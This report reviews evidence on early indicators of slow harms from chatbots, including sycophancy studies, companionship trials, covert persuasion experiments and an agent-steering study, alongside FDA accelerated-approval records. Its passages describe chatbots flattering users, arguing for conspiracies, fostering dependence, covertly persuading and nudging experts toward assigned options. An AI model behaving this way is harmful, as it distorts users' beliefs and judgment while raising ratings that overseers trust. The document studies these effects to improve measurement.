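Hidden traits can also bias the index. Motivated people may find a job sooner and also earn more ten years later, so an index built from the older data will overstate how much the early job raises later earnings. Hung and Chen (2026) try to correct for this in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* by using measurements that reflect the hidden trait, such as test scores from before the training. On data from Job Corps, another training program, their method came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. It still assumes that the program has no effect that bypasses the early measures.

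### The surrogate paradox

In a *surrogate paradox*, a change improves the surrogate and worsens the outcome it stands for. The best-known case concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients who have frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, so the surrogate had improved before the trial proper began. The investigators then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). About two-thirds of the deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed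 to prevent. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

Extra heartbeats can predict death without causing it, for example if a badly damaged heart causes both. Suppressing them would then do no good, and any harm from the drug itself would leave patients worse off. Nobody knew at the time how these drugs caused the deaths, and nothing in the heart recordings had shown the danger. Only comparing deaths between randomly assigned groups could reveal it.

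According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, doctors went on to apply the CAST result to other heart conditions the trial had not studied. But a surrogate that failed for one group of patients and one pair of drugs may still work for other patients or drugs.

Unlike a drug, a software change can produce the paradox in this way without a harmful side effect. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe how it could happen at a streaming service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new design makes 80% of subscribers, who would never have canceled anyway, watch 2 hours more a week. The other 20%, who were close to canceling, watch half an hour less, and 4% of them leave as a result. Average viewing rises by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5 hours, while the service loses 0.8%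 of its subscribers. The same pattern could easily apply to a chatbot that pleases its contented users and slightly worsens things for a vulnerable minority. An average would hide that harm, so a company would need to look at such groups separately.

### How often early and late results disagree

Online platforms face this problem thousands of times a year, because most of their experiments last a few weeks but their managers care about results many months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities who met for a one-day workshop. Its standard case is predicting daily use six months ahead from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. It also mentions that chatbots may pose a similar problem.

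Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that the literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Effects often change in size, however. At Pinterest, one type of notification raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of more advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

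*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most systematic evidence, from 200 Netflix tests of 1,098 new versions of its recommendation algorithms. The researchers compared the conclusions Netflix would have reached from 14 days of data, using a surrogate index, with those it reached after 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time. In these tests, the index would never have led Netflix to launch a version that significantly harmed its metric by day 63.

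That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so an index that called every test inconclusive would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% were clear improvements at 63 days, but it identified only 65% of all such improvements. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is still worthwhile for Netflix, which could make up the loss by running about 53% more tests, each of them much shorter. It would be a poor trade-off for a company looking for rare harms, because more tests of other changes do not make up for a harm that the index missed.

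Sixty-three days is also short. A test at The Boston Globe looked further ahead. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used six months of revenue and reading data to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. The resulting policy did about as well as one based on the actual long-term outcome. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little statistical power, although Yang and colleagues say they could rule out large losses.

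The workshop participants recognized that their optimism was based on a biased sample. Teams usually stop an experiment quickly when it has a large effect, good or bad, so companies have few long records of harmful changes. There is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

### Where reversals cluster

Participants said reversals are more common in pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and changes to content quality. Of these, changes to content quality are the closest to a value choice. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a version of its ranking formula with fewer *quality terms*, the parts of the formula that push down material such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

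YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse in an experiment, users at first put more effort into rephrasing their searches, which would look like higher engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

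Flattery and clickbait both please people immediately, but the harm from flattery may be harder to detect in usage data. Facebook's own activity data eventually showed the problem with clickbait, because users who saw more junk used Facebook less. People might never tire of a flattering chatbot in this way. If someone drifts away from friends and turns to the chatbot instead, their visits will keep rising for as long as the harm continues, and the company's short-run and long-run figures will agree even though that person is worse off.

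All of these studies concern outcomes that a business wants, such as viewing, subscriptions and daily use. When participants say that reversals are rare, they mean that a change that raises use this week usually still raises it next year. This is not evidence that more use is good for people, and the workshop did not study whether changes that raise use can lower well-being. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarizes an earlier workshop whose 18 participants were more hopeful that platforms could serve users and society better by ranking content on signals other than engagement. They also found significant technical barriers, including the quantity and quality of the data.

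### What it takes to build a surrogate for a value choice

Even a sound surrogate can stop predicting the late outcome once people optimize for it. One workshop participant gave the example of engagement on day 7, which might predict engagement on day 60 across many past experiments. If a team sends every user a notification on day 7, engagement that day will rise but will no longer predict engagement on day 60. In a similar example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website reduces the error, because interest is harder to fake on two measures than on one. Training a model on the same ratings that later help to judge it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, makes this problem worse.

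Prentice's condition is also hard to meet when a chatbot's new default is permanent. The condition requires the early measures to capture the default's whole effect, but users' reports in week two cannot capture how the chatbot will affect them in month ten. Researchers can assume that the effect develops by the same rule every week and use that rule to project later effects. The projection misses effects that depend on how long a person has been exposed, unless the early measures already reflect that exposure.

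The weights are also a problem because companies often take them from ordinary user records. People with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer, so these records exaggerate the effect of an extra hour of viewing. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, several methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. A company can get better weights by checking whether its past randomized experiments that moved the early measure also moved the late outcome. This requires at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures, and many companies have too few.

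For a value choice, the late outcome would be something like loneliness, which no company records automatically. To build the first index, researchers would have to measure people's early behavior, wait as long as the effect takes, and then ask the same people how lonely they are. If the effect takes two years, the index could not predict it for at least that long. After that, the company could judge similar changes within weeks, if the index's weights still held for newer models and different users. The workshop's experts agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments, and they thought that even a few were usually worthwhile.

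## Early indicators for the slow social effects of chatbots

Companies and researchers already collect many early indicators of slow harm from chatbots, though an index that predicts loneliness would take years to build. They worry mostly that users may come to depend on a chatbot, grow lonelier, lose the habit of judging for themselves, or drift toward the same opinions. Researchers can measure something related to each of these outcomes within days or weeks, but few have followed people long enough to check whether the early measurement predicts the later outcome.

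### Signs in the conversations

The easiest evidence to collect is in the conversations a company already has. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer site from one week of December 2025. They were looking for *disempowerment*, which they defined as a conversation making people's beliefs about reality less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

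A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the team graded the *potential* for each kind of harm from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. For values, it is severe if a user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance, and for actions, if a user lets the chatbot make many decisions in several areas of life.

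One Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Opus 4.5, graded the rest for potential harm and for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: emotional attachment, dependence, vulnerability, and treating the chatbot as an authority. For conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

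| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

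The severe rates depend heavily on how the grader separates moderate cases from severe ones. Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, that measure also counts a moderate case rated severe as agreement. Anthropic's summary of the study puts moderate potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 245. If Opus 4.5 had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe cases it reported. The rates are more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, because the same grader would probably make similar mistakes on both.

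Sharma and colleagues also note that they studied only one company's consumer product and examined each conversation on its own. They think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. People can also be harmed without realizing it, and most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

The team also tracked the rates over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models but took several months, and the team could not tell whether the model, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed. With a holdout group on the older model, they could have separated a change in the model from the other two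 explanations.

### What users' ratings miss

In the same rated conversations, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential for harm to their beliefs, values or actions was moderate or severe. Ratings fell below the baseline when users seemed to have acted on distorted values or against their own. Treating this drop as a delayed warning is partly circular, because the grader often recognized these cases by the user's regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

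A user's rating of a conversation doesn't show how they would have rated a more balanced one, but experiments can test this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for it or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and talking to it increased their trust in AI. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery similarly raised people's trust in both the model's competence and its morals.

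Companies also train models on such preferences, often through a *preference model*, which predicts which of several replies people would like best. To test whether this favors disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model to select the best answers. As it selected from larger sets, the share of disempowering replies changed little. The preference model was therefore less biased toward such replies than the raw ratings, but it didn't screen them out either.

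Ratings are still useful for finding replies that are rude, wrong or unhelpful. They mislead companies that use them to judge whether a more agreeable chatbot is good for people, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Researchers can learn more about dependence and loneliness by assigning people to different chatbots and questioning them over several weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials of this kind, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

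On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialized slightly less. Since every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonely may have talked more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about heavy use.

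Even the comparisons between randomly assigned groups are hard to interpret. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, the two voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group. But voice also made people talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice against 4.4 with text. If longer conversations make people lonelier, a comparison at equal time leaves out part of the voice's effect.

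In the trial, people assigned personal topics ended up lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. A company that used dependence as a surrogate for loneliness would therefore have preferred the personal topics, a small example of the surrogate paradox. The differences were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.06 on a five-point dependence scale, and faded among people who talked for longer.

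*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial of companionship, run by Oxford researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activations. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

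At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. A company that tested only first impressions would have overestimated the later advantage almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings were more stable and barely differed between the two kinds from the start, so a company that asked about helpfulness would have been misled less.

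Participants grew more attached to the chatbot as their enjoyment faded. Each week they were sadder about ending their conversations. This sadness grew faster among those with a relationship-seeking version, though mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

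The researchers then used standard questionnaires to compare the groups' depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. They found no difference between the warm and cold versions, and could rule out an effect on emotional health larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The attachment may have been harmless, or four weeks may have been too short for it to do damage. Until someone runs a longer trial, growing attachment is a plausible early indicator whose later effects are unknown.

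In their three-week trial of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues found a change in how people felt about their friends and a possible reason for it. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in social satisfaction. The gap might therefore work as an early indicator, although the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot and not the gap, so something else may have caused both changes.

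In a separate experiment by the same team, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people expect talking to a friend, partner or relative to take more effort. The effect was 0.18 standard deviations, close to the 0.20 effect on social satisfaction that the team found after three weeks. The two experiments measured different things in different people, so the match may be a coincidence. A single-session measure would be a useful indicator only if it produced such matches repeatedly.

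### A year on Character.AI

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters and artificial companions. It questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later.

If the chatbot was a large part of someone's daily life at the start, it tended to be so a year later. These people were also more likely to use it for companionship and told it more about themselves. Early use predicted later use fairly well, with a standardized coefficient of 0.43 for intensity, but it predicted well-being much less well. People one standard deviation above average in early intensity scored about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later, through continued heavy use. There was no significant direct association beyond that.

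Heavy users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, and this statistically explained most of the link with lower well-being. But the survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same round, so it cannot show whether the chatbot displaced friends or whether people who had lost touch with friends turned to the chatbot. Only 37% of the original group answered the second survey, and the researchers had to correct statistically for some kinds of user being more likely to return.

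The evidence on loneliness also depends on what an AI companion is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. But in another experiment, texting daily with a companion relieved loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen participant. The people with human partners had met them briefly beforehand, which may explain some of the difference. A company that measured only relief after a chat would have no reason to ask what else the user might have done with the time.

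### Whether people still judge for themselves

Experts can lean on AI heavily without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The specialists had to choose between two defensible options at four points in the analysis and again for the recommendation. A coin flip decided which option each person's agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Nobody told the specialists that their agent had an assigned preference.

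Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own work than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining any of their choices. A survey asking them whether they still thought for themselves would have been falsely reassuring.

The coin flip is a better test because it measures deference without relying on what people believe about themselves. A company could run it on ordinary users with questions that have no right answer. But nobody has shown that the result predicts weaker judgment later. The options were close calls, so accepting a well-argued suggestion may have been a sensible way to save time. To test for lasting damage, researchers would have to take the agent away months later and see whether heavy users analyze data worse than light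 users who started out equally skilled.

People's opinions of advice can also be a poor guide to what they do with it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT preferred its advice to the advice others got from a person, but neither kind of advice changed how much people gave.

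*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports the reverse in a trial with about 4,000 Americans. Talking with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The assistant mostly advised them to cut back. Their understanding of the economics barely changed, so a company that tested only knowledge or beliefs would have missed the effect. Both results suggest that companies should measure behavior directly where they can.

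### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most evidence that chatbots change political opinions comes from single conversations that researchers set up. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

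Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

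Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

The difference is too large to be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The covert effect could then be zero or as large as 0.12, which is still only a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow that range.

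It is less clear why the covert effect was so small. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. If 5% of users had a real exchange about the policy and each of them moved by 21 points, the average would move by about 1 point. It would also move by 1 point if everybody heard a few weak hints. The comparison between covert and open persuasion does not by itself distinguish these cases, but a company would need to monitor them differently. In the first, it should count how often political subjects come up, which it can do from its own records. In the second, it should examine how slanted the replies are.

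A one-point effect may also matter more for a real chatbot than in the experiment, where the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed and so pushed people in different directions. A chatbot with a consistent slant would push everyone the same way, and 1 point among 100 million users is a million people. Nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing. At a constant rate, it would reach about 6 or 7 points in a year, but it might just as well level off after the first few weeks.

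Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world, although every political campaign now has access to the technology. That is good evidence against sudden, dramatic effects, but weaker evidence against a drift of a point or so, which would be hard to notice in any country's opinion polls.

Studies of single conversations do seem to predict how long a conversation's effect lasts. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), the effect of a conversation on polarization persisted for a month. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of a model's arguments for a conspiracy, so how long an effect lasts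 also depends on what people hear next.

In other cases, a single session understates the effect of long use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a relationship-avoiding one, although nobody was trying to persuade them of anything. In a parallel trial of 1,506 people who talked to a chatbot only once, the difference a month later was less than 1 point and could have been due to chance. Desire for AI companionship followed the same pattern.

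A company therefore can't correct single-session results just by scaling them down. A session measures how open persuasion affects people who argue with a chatbot, but the company still has to estimate how many people will have such arguments. The session may capture almost none of the effect on beliefs that form gradually through use.

A narrowing of opinion is harder to detect than a shift in the average. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, and that such a bias can affect answers without users noticing. The paper proposes giving users several contrasting chatbot personas, but the benefits still need to be tested in experiments. A company can quickly test a model's slant with a fixed set of questions, but this does not show whether users' opinions are becoming more alike. Users' average opinion may not show it either.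 If a chatbot moves one user from 3 to 4 on a ten-point scale and another from 7 to 6, the average stays at 5. To detect the narrowing, the company would have to track the spread of opinions in groups that use different versions.

### Sorting the indicators

The table sorts the main candidate indicators by what researchers know about them. Those in the first group predict something measured weeks or months later. Those in the second group have a plausible link to a late outcome, but nobody has tested that link over a long enough period. Those in the last group have misled people, or would have in the experiments above.

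| Early indicator | Late outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts a later measurement** | | |
| Intensity of early use | Dependence | Predicted use a year later but hardly predicted well-being (Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI) |
| Dependence score after one week | Dependence | Predicted the same score after four weeks (Fang and colleagues) |
| Opinion change after one open conversation | Shifted opinion | Effects lasted three to four weeks |
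| **Plausible but untested** | | |
| Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less | Dependence | Appeared within four weeks, with no measured harm yet |
| Feeling as well understood by a chatbot as by people | Loneliness | Accounted for part of the fall in social satisfaction at three weeks |
| Less time with people in person | Loneliness | Went with lower well-being, but in the same survey |
| Severe potential in transcripts | Weaker judgment | No follow-up of individual users |
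| Following an AI's randomly assigned preference | Weaker judgment | One task, 50 experts |
| Political slant of a model's answers | Shifted or narrower opinion | No measured link to users' later opinions |
| **Misleading** | | |
| Thumbs-up and satisfaction ratings | All four | Higher for flattery and for false beliefs |
| Enjoyment at the first session | Lasting approval | Overstated the appeal of warm chatbots almost threefold |
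| Users' own sense of independence | Weaker judgment | Most experts thought the AI's choices were theirs |
| Size of opinion change in one open conversation | Effect of everyday use | About ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion |

The first group is weaker than its label suggests. Two of its three indicators predict a later measurement of much the same thing. That helps a company judge whether a habit will last, but it does not show whether the habit is bad for people. None of the three has passed anything like Prentice's test, which requires the early measure to account for the whole effect on the late outcome.

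Opinion change after an open conversation predicts fairly well what the same people will think a month later, but it is a poor guide to the effects of eight weeks of ordinary chatting. A company should therefore record which decisions it based on each indicator.

### What validation would take

Long panels, which question the same people repeatedly, are the obvious way to move an indicator into the first group for an outcome that matters, but people drop out. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, discussing emotional topics for a month left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than discussing politics. Detecting a difference that small takes about 4,400 people per group at the end of the study, before adjusting for starting scores. If only 37% returned after a year, as in the Character.AI panel, each group would need nearly 12,000 people at the start. The sample would still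 be biased if people harmed by the chatbot were less likely to return.

A panel of volunteers who choose their own chatbot can't show what caused a change, so the panel should include a long-running holdout group. A longer version of the trial by Kirk and colleagues would be even better. That trial tested 20 combinations of five chatbot versions, two kinds of topic, and memory switched on or off. For each combination, researchers could calculate the early effect on, say, sadness at ending a conversation, and the effect on loneliness a year later. If the combinations with the largest early effects also had the largest late ones, a company could reasonably use the sadness measure to judge its next change in warmth. The original trial ended too early for this comparison. Warmth had not changed participants' social health after four weeks, so there was no late effect to predict.

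Researchers also have to connect what happens in the chats to what happens in people's lives. Fang and colleagues did this for a month by running automatic classifiers on more than 300,000 messages and giving the same people questionnaires. Company privacy rules make this harder over a year or more. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study trends. With volunteers' permission, a company could keep the classifier scores from their chats, delete the text, and send them a short loneliness questionnaire every few months.

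Even a well-run panel might miss the people most at risk. About 1 conversation in 300 in Anthropic's sample showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. If the same share applied to people, a trial of 2,028 would include about seven of them. An indicator could fail for those seven and still look reliable overall. Researchers would have to recruit vulnerable users deliberately and monitor them closely throughout. Researchers could not ethically assign these users to a chatbot they expected to do harm, but they could randomly assign some of them to a less flattering version of the chatbot they already use and see whether their lives improve.

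## Provisional authorization and the duty to confirm

AI companies don't have to run a long trial or a panel when they change a default, but drug companies in the United States must run further trials of medicines they sell under accelerated approval, the best-studied form of provisional authorization. More than thirty years of records show how often the promised evidence arrives and what regulators do when it is unfavorable.

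### How accelerated approval works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up the accelerated approval pathway in 1992, when people with AIDS could not wait for long trials. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and affects a surrogate endpoint that the FDA considers "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency also accepts an effect on an early clinical event, such as when a baby is born, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict later health or survival. It considers how severe the condition is and whether patients have other treatments.

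The company must then complete a confirmatory study. If the study shows a benefit, the FDA converts the provisional approval into a regular one. If the study fails, or the company does not pursue it with "due diligence", the FDA can withdraw the approval. Each approval covers one use of a drug, called an indication, so a drug can lose its approval for lung cancer but keep it for melanoma.

The early evidence is usually thin. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 cancer approvals that had since been converted to full approval or withdrawn. For 112 of them, the main measure was the response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount. The typical trial had 130 patients, and two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group. Tumors seldom shrink without treatment, so a high response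 rate is good evidence that the drug does something, but it does not show that patients live longer. Accepting this uncertainty gets important drugs to patients about three years sooner, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

### How often the evidence arrives

Edward Cliff, Ian Liu and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, all of which had at least five years to produce confirming evidence. According to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, the American Association for Cancer Research's account of their work, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43% of the approvals, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Another 22% had been withdrawn, and 15% were still open after a median of 6.3 years. In whole numbers,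 the FDA converted 29 approvals and trials showed a benefit for about 20, so at least nine became permanent without a demonstrated benefit.

The gap comes from what the FDA accepts as confirmation. In the team's larger sample of 129 approvals, the FDA had converted 48. Of those conversions, 40% rested on longer survival and 44% on *progression-free survival*, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, which is often a surrogate itself. Seven rested on tumor shrinkage, the kind of evidence that usually supports the provisional approval. One followed a trial with a negative result. Cliff pointed out that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it can no longer easily hold the company to further trials.

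Tibau and Cliff's team covered a longer period, examining 167 cancer indications granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had been converted to regular approval, 19% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still open. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal. The withdrawal figure leaves out any failures among the 34 open approvals, which may be the slowest. Only 12 of the 31 withdrawals were for lack of benefit alone. Nine had no confirmatory data, and the other ten involved concerns about safety, efficacy or both.

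Among the 102 conversions, a third of the confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer. These trials also finished sooner, with a median of 2.2 years to conversion compared with 3.7 for the rest. Tibau and colleagues therefore advise doctors and patients to treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign.

Employees of Amgen, a company that sells cancer drugs, have defended the program. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, counted 278 accelerated approvals for all diseases. Half had been converted to regular approval, after a median of 3.2 years, and 12% had been withdrawn. Beakes-Read and colleagues call the program "largely successful" and see the failures as an expected result of approving drugs quickly. Of the 107 approvals still open, 77 had been on the market for less than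 the median 3.2 years. Of the other 30 approvals, 22 were on schedule, three were late and five were "dangling", the FDA's informal term for drugs that stay on sale although their trials failed to confirm a benefit.

That is a fair answer to critics who judge the program by its worst cases, but 12 of the 22 approvals on schedule were following a revised schedule. Beakes-Read and colleagues also report that the median time to withdrawal fell from 10.4 years for approvals of the 1990s to 3.5 years for those since 2012. This comparison is biased toward shorter times for the recent group, because an approval from 2015 was at most seven years old when they stopped counting, so a withdrawal after ten years could not yet have shown up. Events in 2021 are better evidence of improvement. The FDA put six dangling approvals before a public advisory committee, and later that year companies gave up four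 dangling approvals, though not necessarily ones the committee had discussed.

The critics and the Amgen team use similar counts and disagree mainly about what conversion proves. Beakes-Read and colleagues treat each conversion as a confirmed benefit, while Cliff's team asked what the trial supporting it had measured.

China's program is younger, and its record is harder to interpret. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, examined cancer approvals in China and the United States that rested on trials without a comparison group. By August 2025, China had converted 24% of its 105 approvals to full approval and seen two withdrawals, the first in 2024. Only 5% of its open approvals had passed their deadline, compared with 27% in the United States, but most Chinese deadlines are three to five years long and many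 approvals are recent. The conditions are also vaguer. Of the 69 Chinese approvals with public review reports, 67 did not specify which outcome the confirmatory study had to measure, which makes it hard for a company to fail.

| Approvals followed | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 US cancer approvals, 2013–2017 (AACR) | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| 167 US cancer approvals, 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | 61% | 19% | 20% |
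| 278 US approvals for all diseases, 1992–2021 (Beakes-Read and colleagues) | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 161 US cancer approvals without a comparison group, to August 2025 (Du and colleagues) | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| 105 Chinese cancer approvals without a comparison group, to August 2025 (Du and colleagues) | 24% | 2% | 74% |

### Makena

Makena shows where delays arise when the evidence for a drug is bad. It is a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who have already had one premature baby. In a trial from 1999 to 2002, fewer of the women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks. The FDA judged this result reasonably likely to predict fewer deaths and serious illnesses among newborns, and approved the drug in February 2011 on condition that the company complete a second trial.

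That trial enrolled 1,708 women and found no benefit to newborns and no reduction in births before 37 weeks, according to the FDA drug center's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). Because the second trial did not reproduce the reduction in early births found in the first, the approval failed before anyone could test whether later births would have meant healthier babies. The drug center wrote that it would not have approved Makena if it had originally seen both trials.

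| Step | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the confirmatory trial | February 2011 to 2019 | 8 years |
| Reviewing the result and proposing withdrawal | 2019 to 2020 | About 1½ years |
| Waiting for the hearing the company had requested | 2020 to October 2022 | 2 years |
| Reaching a final decision | October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 months |

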